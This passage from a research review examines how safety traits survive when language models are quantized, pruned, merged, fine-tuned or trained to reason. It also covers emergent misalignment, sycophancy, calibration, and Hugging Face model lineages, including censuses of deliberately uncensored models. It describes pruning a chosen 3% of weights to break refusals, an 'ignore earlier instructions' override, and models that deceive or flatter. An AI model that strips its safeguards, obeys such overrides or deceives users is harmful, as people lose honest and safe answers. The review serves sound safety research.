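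At 8 bits, none of the three models shifted significantly, though the judge's verdict still changed on 3 to 10% of prompts when an opening was supplied. The changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out. A tester who looked only at individual prompts could mistake them for damage.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya built six versions of each of the two models that had shifted, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using shuffled or random errors. Their shifts went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and doubling the error roughly doubled it. At half the real error, Llama's perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, but its jailbreak compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 points. The direction of the change therefore depends on the pattern of errors,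 and a perplexity check can miss the change.

This may explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B by 23 points. Kaya found that AWQ barely changed the model's compliance with jailbreaks and that GPTQ lowered it by 5 points. The two studies used different prompts and probably different software for the rounding.

If shifts like Kaya's are unrelated to the parent's refusal rate, they would add noise to the children's scores and reduce the share of the variation that parents account for, but they would not change the average or the parent–offspring slope. Three models are too few to check this, and Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results suggest that some methods lower the scores.

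### Quantizing a model's working memory

Some systems keep the weights unchanged and quantize the KV cache, which stores intermediate results about the text a model has already processed. This changes the deployment context without creating a new model, but the effect can be equally large. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models and found that refusals collapsed at 6 bits in one Qwen model, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits in the Llama and Gemma models.

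At 6 bits, the Qwen model also lost much of its capability to follow instructions, with its score falling from 69.5% to 16.8%. A fair comparison of parent and child therefore requires the same cache precision for both.

### Deleting a chosen 3% of the weights

The best-known evidence that pruning can separate safety from capability is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat by how much deleting it would change the model's error. For a weight W, the score is approximately

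I(W) = |W × ∂L/∂W|,

averaged over examples, where L is the error. They calculated it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then deleted weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

Removing about 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six language tasks was largely unaffected. Wei and colleagues tried many combinations of cutoffs to find weights that mattered only for safety. Ordinary pruning doesn't search for those weights, so this result shows what a deliberate attacker could do.

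Later work suggests that safety need not be so concentrated. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually deleted the weights most important to safety during fine-tuning and trained the rest of the model to take over their role. Across four models, this cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved general ability. The concentration that Wei and colleagues found may therefore result from how developers trained those models.

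Pruning can increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights that contribute to unsafe answers, which raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts as well as before, which the paper interprets as a sign that it still understood them.

### Ordinary pruning

Most developers prune models to save memory or time, but pruning can harm skills and safeguards together. Hong and colleagues set two of every four weights to zero in their 13-billion-weight models, and at least three aspects of trustworthiness fell by more than 5 points. Overall, the pruned models did worse than quantized models of the same size on both trustworthiness and general performance. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) removed 30% of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and found that sparing the parts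 involved in refusals raised refusal rates by up to 50% for the same amount of computation.

Removing whole layers hurts some capabilities far more than safety. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four small models, then briefly retrained them on answers from the original versions, a step known as healing. The table shows the share of each original score that remained. The safety score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones.

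| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, pruned | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Knowledge, pruned | 76% | 57% | 87% | 72% |
| Safety, pruned | 75% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| Math, healed | 38% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| Safety, healed | 104% | 96% | 104% | 96% |

The safety score overstates how much safety the pruned models kept, because a model that refused at random would score 50%. Correcting for this lowers the share of safety kept to 29–64%. The share of unsafe prompts refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Refusals still survived much better than math or the ability to call software tools, which almost disappeared in all four models. Dhoka and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the lost refusals may have been replaced by harmless nonsense.

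Healing restored safety because a sixth of the training data was about refusing. In a version of the experiment without this data, the Qwen model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before pruning. However, the version trained with this data also refused 59% of harmless prompts, slightly more than the original model's 51%.

From these figures, the parent–offspring slope for pruned models before healing is roughly 1.0 for the safety score (standard error 0.4) and close to zero for math, because every child scored near zero in math whatever its parent's score. This is only weak evidence, since leaving out OLMo lowers the safety slope to 0.5 and the four models lost different numbers of layers. If the pattern held up, safety would be more heritable than a capability, the reverse of the usual claim.

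### Comparing the pathways

Compression often leaves safety nearly unchanged, which is evidence against any general claim that derivative models lose it. At 8 bits, neither capability nor safety changed much in any of the three weight-quantization studies. Refusals also changed little at 5 and 6 bits in Kadadekar's tests, and in the Q4_K_M format in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's. At 4 bits, the outcome depends on the model and on how the software rounds. At 3 bits or fewer, even methods that preserve knowledge risk large hidden losses of safety.

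None of the studies in the table estimated a parent–offspring slope.

| Pathway | Capability kept | Refusals or safety kept | Models tested | Slope estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear merge of two specialists (Choudhary and colleagues) | 16% of harm grading | 92% of refusals | One pair | No |
| Merge with an untuned base model (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*) | Nearly all hazardous knowledge | Falls to about the base model's level | 2 | No |
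| 8-bit rounding (Kaya) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 3 | No |
| Simple 4-bit rounding (Kaya) | Perplexity 4–15% higher | 92% to 119% in the two models that shifted | 3 | No |
| 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ (Kadadekar) | Text quality held in 7 of 11 versions | 12 to 68 points lost in those 7 | 6 | No |
| 3-bit AWQ (Hong and colleagues) | All but 3 points of knowledge | About 10 points lost on the worst measure | 1 | No |
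| Deleting a chosen 3% of weights (Wei and colleagues) | Nearly all | Under 10% | 2 | No |
| Removing layers, before healing (Dhoka and colleagues) | 0–7% of math, 57–87% of knowledge | 75–85% of the safety score | 4 | Only the rough calculation above |

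## Whether values and calibration pass to descendants

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still lie, flatter its users, stereotype people or give wrong answers confidently. So a child model that refuses the same requests as its parent may still have lost or gained other safety traits.

### Turning a chat model into a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often make them from ordinary chat models. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with chat models from the same families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: supervised fine-tuning on examples of worked reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good solutions, and distillation from a stronger reasoning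 model. The table shows the average for each group.

| | Chat models | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, system prompt forbids it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Moral judgments correct | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refuses to make a moral judgment | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
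| Declines questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

The supervised models became much more toxic but no more likely to stereotype people under a neutral prompt. The distilled models were hardly more toxic, but they stereotyped people twice as often and were more willing to answer questions about events they could not know about.

The results for privacy differed again. Kini and colleagues put personal details such as Social Security numbers in the prompt, along with three examples of refusing to disclose them, and then asked for the details. Chat models leaked them 22.4% of the time, supervised models 82.7% and distilled models 5.1%. But the distilled models scored 20% for safety on adversarial requests, compared with 80% for their chat counterparts.

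Some of these changes are probably losses of capability, because the supervised models answered almost no questions correctly about news from any period. Their accuracy and refusal rates on moral judgments add up to 108%, so the two figures can't be shares of the same set of answers.

A more serious problem is that the chat models used as baselines are not always the parents. For the smallest Qwen models, Kini and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the baseline for all three methods. But DeepSeek made its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is not a chat model, and DeepScaleR, the reinforcement-learning model, started from DeepSeek's distilled model. If the rest of the reinforcement-learning group has a similar history, its true parents resemble the models in the last column of the table. Reinforcement learning would then have roughly halved refusals to make moral judgments,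 from 32% to 16%, instead of raising them from almost zero.

Kini and colleagues link the losses to how far each child's answers had drifted from the chat model's, measured by KL divergence. But drift seems to predict individual traits poorly. On toxicity prompts with a neutral system prompt, the divergence was 346 for the reinforcement-learning model and 357 for the distilled one, but average toxicity rose by 14 points in the reinforcement-learning group and 3 points in the distilled group.

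### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes evidence that training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency, perhaps because people favor answers that agree with them.

Reasoning training has a less certain effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which this training made models more resistant to pressure. But in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models drifted toward the user's view under pressure as much as their non-reasoning counterparts. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) may explain the disagreement, since it found that reasoning can either correct an initially sycophantic answer or lead a model to give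 one.

The usual measure of sycophancy is how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that this mixes up how far an objection moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mostly changes the second. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of the original answer by 1 in both parent and child. A parent that was 62% confident falls to 38% and changes its answer, while a child that was 88% confident falls to 73% and keeps it. The child looks less sycophantic even though the objection moved it just as far, and if its extra confidence is unwarranted, the apparent improvement comes from worse calibration.

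### How well a political preference survives

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a parent–offspring experiment on values. It uses survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. Liu and colleagues trained eleven parent models from Llama-3.1-8B, varying the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0 to 100%. The parents' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Liu and colleagues then trained each parent further on each of the eleven mixtures.

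After a second round of supervised fine-tuning on data that was 40 to 60% Democratic, every child was politically balanced, whatever its parent's preference. After direct preference optimization on balanced data, the children stayed close to their parents. For the same trait and the same parents, the parent–offspring slope was therefore near zero with supervised fine-tuning and probably closer to 1 with direct preference optimization.

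*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference optimization on popular datasets hardly changes them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the experimenters made the values in those answers differ more, preference optimization overrode the values set by fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues found that parents passed on how firmly a child holds a preference as well as the preference itself, a difference that the child's score may not show. Among children that favored Democrats after two stages of training, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer flipped 39% of answers if the parent had been neutral, but 14% if the parent had also favored Democrats.

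Reward models provide stronger evidence that values pass through weights. These models score answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually make them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those made from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those made from Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The unmodified Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

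Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both parents on the same data and settings to rule out a shared recipe as the cause. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons, and even then reward models made from Qwen still differed from both of the others.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow subject can shift values that the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that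 the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

Follow-ups suggest that the effect is real but uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models, with copies trained on secure code as controls. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their controls in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer to the harms in their test, misaligned all 12.

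In five of the seven affected code runs, stopping earlier would have avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. Developers can therefore often prevent this loss if they test for it during training.

The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of insecure code, bad advice and similar material, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

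Δ = (child's rate − parent's rate) / (1 − parent's rate).

The average shift was 0.23 for children trained on bad answers and −0.02 for control children, nearly all of which were trained on the same prompts with good answers, so the bad answers caused the change. The shift varied by parent, from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, which may account for part of its score. The Qwen result may be an artifact, because the adapters left much of that model's unusual architecture unmodified.

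Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable (r = 0.67). The two results are compatible, since the largest models drive that correlation and Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters.

### Weakly inherited, or inherited as a bundle?

These average changes don't show whether better parents still have better children. Domingues and colleagues report enough data to calculate rough slopes for three behaviors on which the parents differed. Each slope compares the eight parents' rates with the average rate of their 13 children.

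| Behavior | Parents' rates | Average rise | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6–48% | 11 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hallucination | 18–46% | 19 points | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Deception | 40–70% | 21 points | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Less sycophantic parent models had less sycophantic children even after harmful training, but honesty did not pass down as consistently. The two Gemma 3 parents lied least, about 40% of the time, but their children lied 75% of the time, more than the children of some less honest parents. This contrast between sycophancy and honesty is only suggestive because there were just eight parents, six of them Gemma or Qwen models.

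Schreiber and Goldstein report that better-aligned parents lost more alignment (r = −0.60), which would also suggest a slope below 1. But noise in the parents' scores alone can produce such a correlation.

Vulnerability seems to depend strongly on the parent. When Domingues and colleagues ranked the eight parents by how much their children deteriorated, the rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.80. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a child's alignment scores on particular questions from the parent's activations before the harmful training. These results match the earlier finding that a child inherits how well its refusals withstand fine-tuning.

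There is also good evidence that a model's values are linked to one another. Nadaf gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The directions of these differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects, as if the model had one general representation of a reckless character. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

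On this account, the parent already contains the bad character, and narrow training brings it out. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behavior without bringing out the bad character. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, training on the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on the original, so Betley and colleagues' control did not replicate in this smaller model.

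The link between values is strong but incomplete. Domingues and colleagues estimated how many independent directions their eight behaviors moved in, using

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. D would be 8 if the behaviors varied independently and 1 if they always moved together. It was 1.63. Abusive content, discrimination, hostility to humans and hallucination followed the overall shift closely, with correlations of about 0.9. Deception (0.65) and help with weapons of mass destruction (0.59) followed it less closely. The calculation removes differences between datasets, so much of what remains is that Ministral got worse at nearly everything and Qwen3.8 at nothing. A different set of parents might give a larger D.

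Other experiments also show that honesty and alignment can change separately. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a loss of alignment or truthfulness in 15 code-trained runs, but only five of these lost both. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2%. Shifting the child's activations toward honesty then raised that score to 79.4%, well above the parent's, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned.

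Harmless narrow training may have no such common direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training models to like teams from the American South or the coasts changed their political answers, but not consistently to the left or right. Some of that change was incoherence.

The best reading is that harmful narrow training shifts a set of partly linked values, and that the size of the shift depends on the parent model. The results are weak evidence that differences between parents disappear, except perhaps for honesty.

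### Why calibration appears and then fades

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because its error measure rewards them. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, word A comes next 70% of the time and word B 30%. If a model gives A the probability q, its average error is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning that pays one point for a correct answer has a different optimum. If A is the right answer 70% of the time and the model picks it with probability q, the average reward is

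0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, and its probabilities no longer reflect its chance of being wrong. Benchmarks add to the problem, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the chat template brought the total increase in error to 15.8%, so a tester who uses the template for the child but not the parent will slightly overstate how much instruction tuning worsened calibration.

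Reasoning training can make calibration worse still. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers left models far too confident in wrong answers. It also showed mathematically that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Training the two separately kept the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and greatly reduced the overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead added a calibration term to the reward, and the resulting models were better calibrated than even the base model. Whether reasoning training harms calibration therefore depends on what developers reward.

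Developers can often repair much of the damage without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores z for the possible answers by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With two possible answers and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, but the answers keep their order, so the model's top answer doesn't change. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline in several earlier studies. Developers usually choose T with labeled examples, but *BaseCal* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels and instead picks the T that brings the child's probabilities closest to those of its base model.

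When a single temperature is enough to recalibrate a child model, the child's confidence scores still rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and only their scale has changed. Temperature scaling can't fix a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history, or one that gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones. These studies measure average changes, so they don't show whether the best-calibrated parents have the best-calibrated children.

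### Is there one heritability for safety?

Safety traits don't rise and fall together across models, so a single figure for them would not make sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 134 chat models on eight safety tests. One underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, labeled strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and contextual harm, together explained 77%. Strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness, so you can tell almost nothing about how truthful a model is from how readily it refuses.

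*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that failures of truthfulness, refusal and resistance to flattery were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.40).

Refusal rates on different sets of plainly harmful requests are therefore likely to rise and fall together, and models that refuse more of these requests are likely to refuse more harmless ones too. Toxicity and discrimination change along with refusal rates when a model is trained on harmful data, but not reliably when it is trained to reason. Honesty and calibration have to be measured separately.

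A slope is meaningful only for a specific trait and type of training. An overall "safety heritability" would average slopes as different as 0.9 for sycophancy and 0.1 for deception, so it would depend on how each trait was weighted. It would also vary with the training method, as the results for political preferences did.

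## Which derivative models get made and copied

The experiments so far show what can happen to a trait when someone makes a derivative model, but whether a population of models becomes less safe also depends on which models developers build on and copy. Refusals can stay common even though fine-tuning weakens them, if most developers start from safe parents. If developers prefer parents that rarely refuse, refusals can become rare even when every child inherits its parent's traits perfectly.

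### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees of 1.86 million models from metadata, a short structured record of each model's license, languages, task and similar details. About two-thirds of the models also had a model card, a longer descriptive document.

To compare two models, they turned each record into a list of numbers, one per term. A term got a high number if it was frequent in that record and rare in others. The similarity of two lists v₁ and v₂ is

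similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|),

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the records share no terms. They followed only fine-tuning links, because adapters and quantized copies seldom have children of their own and merges have several parents.

Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs of models did. As mentioned earlier, siblings were also more alike than parent and child, and a short calculation shows why this points to directed change. Suppose each child differs from its parent by a shift d that all siblings share, plus an independent random change with an average squared size of s². The average squared distances are then

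parent to child: |d|² + s²
sibling to sibling: 2s².

If changes are purely random, d is zero and siblings are further from each other than from their parent. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if |d|² is greater than s², meaning the shared shift is larger than the typical individual change.

Software that generates model cards may cause part of that shared shift. About 30% of derivative models' cards contain phrases such as "automatically generated", and a tool that fills in the same fields for every child would make siblings look alike. The averages also mostly reflect the children of very popular parents, because a parent with 500 children has 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two children has one.

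Individual traits also changed mostly in one direction. The license changed on 15% of 320,065 parent–child links. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of licenses that best fit these changes, and 84% of the changes moved forward in it, compared with about half if changes were random. The task changed on 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, drifting strongly toward English, and had model cards about half as long.

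Some of the lost license terms were legal safeguards. Google's license for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the same agreement. When a Gemma derivative had a different license, it was most often a permissive one without these limits.

These are changes in how developers describe their models, not in how the models behave. When *Safety Direction Adapter* tested public derivatives, neither a model's stated task nor a safety note on its card reliably indicated how its safety had changed. The family trees also include only the links that developers recorded.

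### What counts as reproductive success

Biologists can measure an animal's reproductive success by counting its surviving offspring, but for AI models there are at least four possible measures, and each can be misleading.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Distribution | Automated software inflates them, and they miss use through hosted services |
| Likes | Approval | Most models get almost none |
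| Children | What the next generation can inherit | Developers don't record every parent |
| Use in applications | What people encounter | Researchers can see only public code |

Different measures rank different models first. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was a small model that detects explicit images. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that the most downloaded text generators tend to be small and aren't necessarily the most liked.

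How widely a model's traits are inherited depends mostly on the number of models derived directly from it. User exposure to those traits depends mostly on downloads and applications. A compressed copy with a million downloads and no derivatives affects many users this year, but no later models inherit its traits.

Download counts need cleaning before they are a good measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, counting at most one download per user per day. Old models still looked too popular because some software downloads them automatically during routine tests, so many of the analyses counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whether to credit a derivative's downloads to the derivative or to its base model. Crediting the base model is closer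 to counting descendants.

Many downloads are repackaged copies of someone else's model. Three organizations that specialize in converting and compressing models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, and merged models 1.3%. Compression to 5 bits or more usually leaves refusals almost unchanged, so fine-tuning and merging may affect the models people run less than the number of fine-tuned and merged models suggests.

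### Do better or safer models spread further?

Users seem to favor capable models, but only loosely. Kahana and colleagues found that the official versions of Qwen2.5-3B received more than 80% of the downloads in their family. The best official version scored about 13 points higher than the average tested model. If every official version scored as well as the best one and the remaining 20% of downloads went to average models, the download-weighted mean score would be about 10 points higher than the plain mean. This is a rough estimate of the selection differential for capability, and it is probably too high because the official version without chat training is likely to score lower than the best one.

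This advantage may come more from the reputation of official releases than from testing by users. Kahana and colleagues found a rarely downloaded derivative of Llama-3.1-8B that solved 96.0% of school math problems, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. More than 90% of such overlooked models had no documentation of the skill they excelled at.

Models with longer documentation tend to be more popular. Wu and colleagues started from all 2,669,500 public models on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and not too small, only 7% had two or more likes. Within that 7%, the most downloaded tenth had model cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Model card length was the best single predictor of both downloads and likes, though developers may also write more about models that are already popular. Reporting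 test results in the metadata made a negligible difference.

None of these studies measured safety, so they can't show whether safer models get more downloads or more derivatives. Kahana and colleagues have already matched download counts to capability scores, so running a refusal test on the models in their collection would be a good way to find out.

Which derivative models get made and copied may depend on a small number of parent models. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads, which would be about 30 models out of two million. This is hard to reconcile with Longpre and colleagues' cleaned data, in which the 2,875 leading models accounted for about half of downloads. Even if downloads are only as concentrated as Longpre and colleagues found, a safety flaw in one popular parent could matter more than flaws in thousands of obscure uploads.

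### Safety lost by accident

A population of models can become less safe because children lose safety by accident, developers remove it on purpose, or users prefer models without it. Accidental loss is a transmission bias, because it makes children less safe than their parents whether or not anyone wants that. Deliberate removal also changes the child, but only where a developer wants an unsafe model. User preference is selection, and it could make a population less safe even if every child were as safe as its parent.

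Accidental loss of safety has the best experimental support. In the laboratory, training on harmless instruction data often raises harmful compliance by 15 to 25 points. The evidence from published models is weaker. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared 12 public models with the official chat models in their families. The Llama-3.2-1B group averaged 4.9 points lower on safety, and the Qwen3-1.7B group averaged 0.7 points higher.

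Those averages include a model that never had chat training and two that developers apparently made unsafe on purpose. The table shows the average changes without these three.

| Change from the official chat model, in points | Six Llama derivatives | Three Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −3.3 | +1.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −10.1 | −10.4 |
| Harmless requests accepted | +3.2 | −20.6 |

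Both groups lost more capability than safety, the opposite of the usual claim. The Qwen group's gain in safety comes from a single model, trained to call software functions. Its safety score rose 18.5 points, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell 30 points, so it had become less willing, or less able, to answer requests of any kind. The other two Qwen models lost 6.5 points of safety on average.

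Nine small, hand-picked models can't establish a general rate. A Llama derivative whose developer had removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the official model, so the safety tests may also have been insensitive to differences between models this small.

New official models can make a population of models safer even while fine-tuning accidentally makes some of their derivatives less safe. Nakao and Takemoto found no significant average difference between published medical models and their general-purpose counterparts. When they analyzed 45 open models together, newer and larger models violated medical ethics less often. Model family explained almost none of the variation that remained after accounting for size and release date.

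### Safety removed on purpose

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), is a census of Hugging Face models that developers deliberately modified to remove refusals. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

| Type of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |

Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the copying was uneven. One developer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them produced only one. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Altered models made up most of the uploads from two of these accounts but only 6% from the third, so some of the copying is probably indiscriminate.

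The three types add up to 12,182 models, less than 0.5% of the 2.67 million public models that Wu and colleagues counted at about the same time. The share among chat models must be higher, because the 2.67 million include image generators, speech models and classifiers.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. If altered models made up 5% of all chat models, this difference would raise average harmful compliance by about 3 points. The average isn't the best measure of the danger, however, because someone who wants harmful answers needs only one model that will give them.

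Sokhansanj found 8,608 apparently altered models with a total of 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts received 60.6% of the altered models' downloads. The 43.1 million is about 2% of the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues reported. This probably overstates the altered models' share of all downloads, because Sokhansanj's figure includes repeated downloads by the same user. But text generators received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, so the altered models' share of text-generator downloads could be several times higher.

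Both counts are approximate. Sokhansanj's search keywords included "roleplay", which may have caught models with their refusals intact. 10a Labs relied on one pass by an AI classifier and did not check its accuracy against human labels.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that used, recommended or defaulted to altered models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install and run. The supply of new originals did not jump until November, when it rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs concludes that application growth follows ease of deployment more closely than it follows supply.

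The timing fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. AI applications of every kind may have multiplied in the same months, and the census has no comparison group of applications built on unmodified models. If the conclusion is right, though, the number of altered models is a poor measure of how many people use them.

### Do users avoid models that refuse?

Refusals put some users off. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what such users did next to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

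Kireyev analyzed 13 combinations of a model and a source of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. The adjustment for the type of request reduced the drop after a refusal from 21 points to 3 for one older model, Koala-13B, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway.

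The reaction to refusals also depends on the users. In ordinary traffic, a GPT-4o refusal led to a drop of 7.6 points, but the drop was only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Many GPT-3.5 Turbo users tried again after a refusal.

Votes suggest a stronger dislike of refusals. Kireyev cites an earlier analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%, though the analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests. If developers tune models to win such votes, users' dislike of refusals could make the population of models less safe even if nobody seeks out an unsafe one.

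None of this shows that people choose less safe models. Users who leave a conversation don't necessarily switch to another model, and the users in both sources were mostly enthusiasts talking to models that are now old. Evidence about actual choices is limited and mixed. People have downloaded altered models tens of millions of times, but Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 available on a large hosting service. That could be because demand is low or because hosting companies are cautious.

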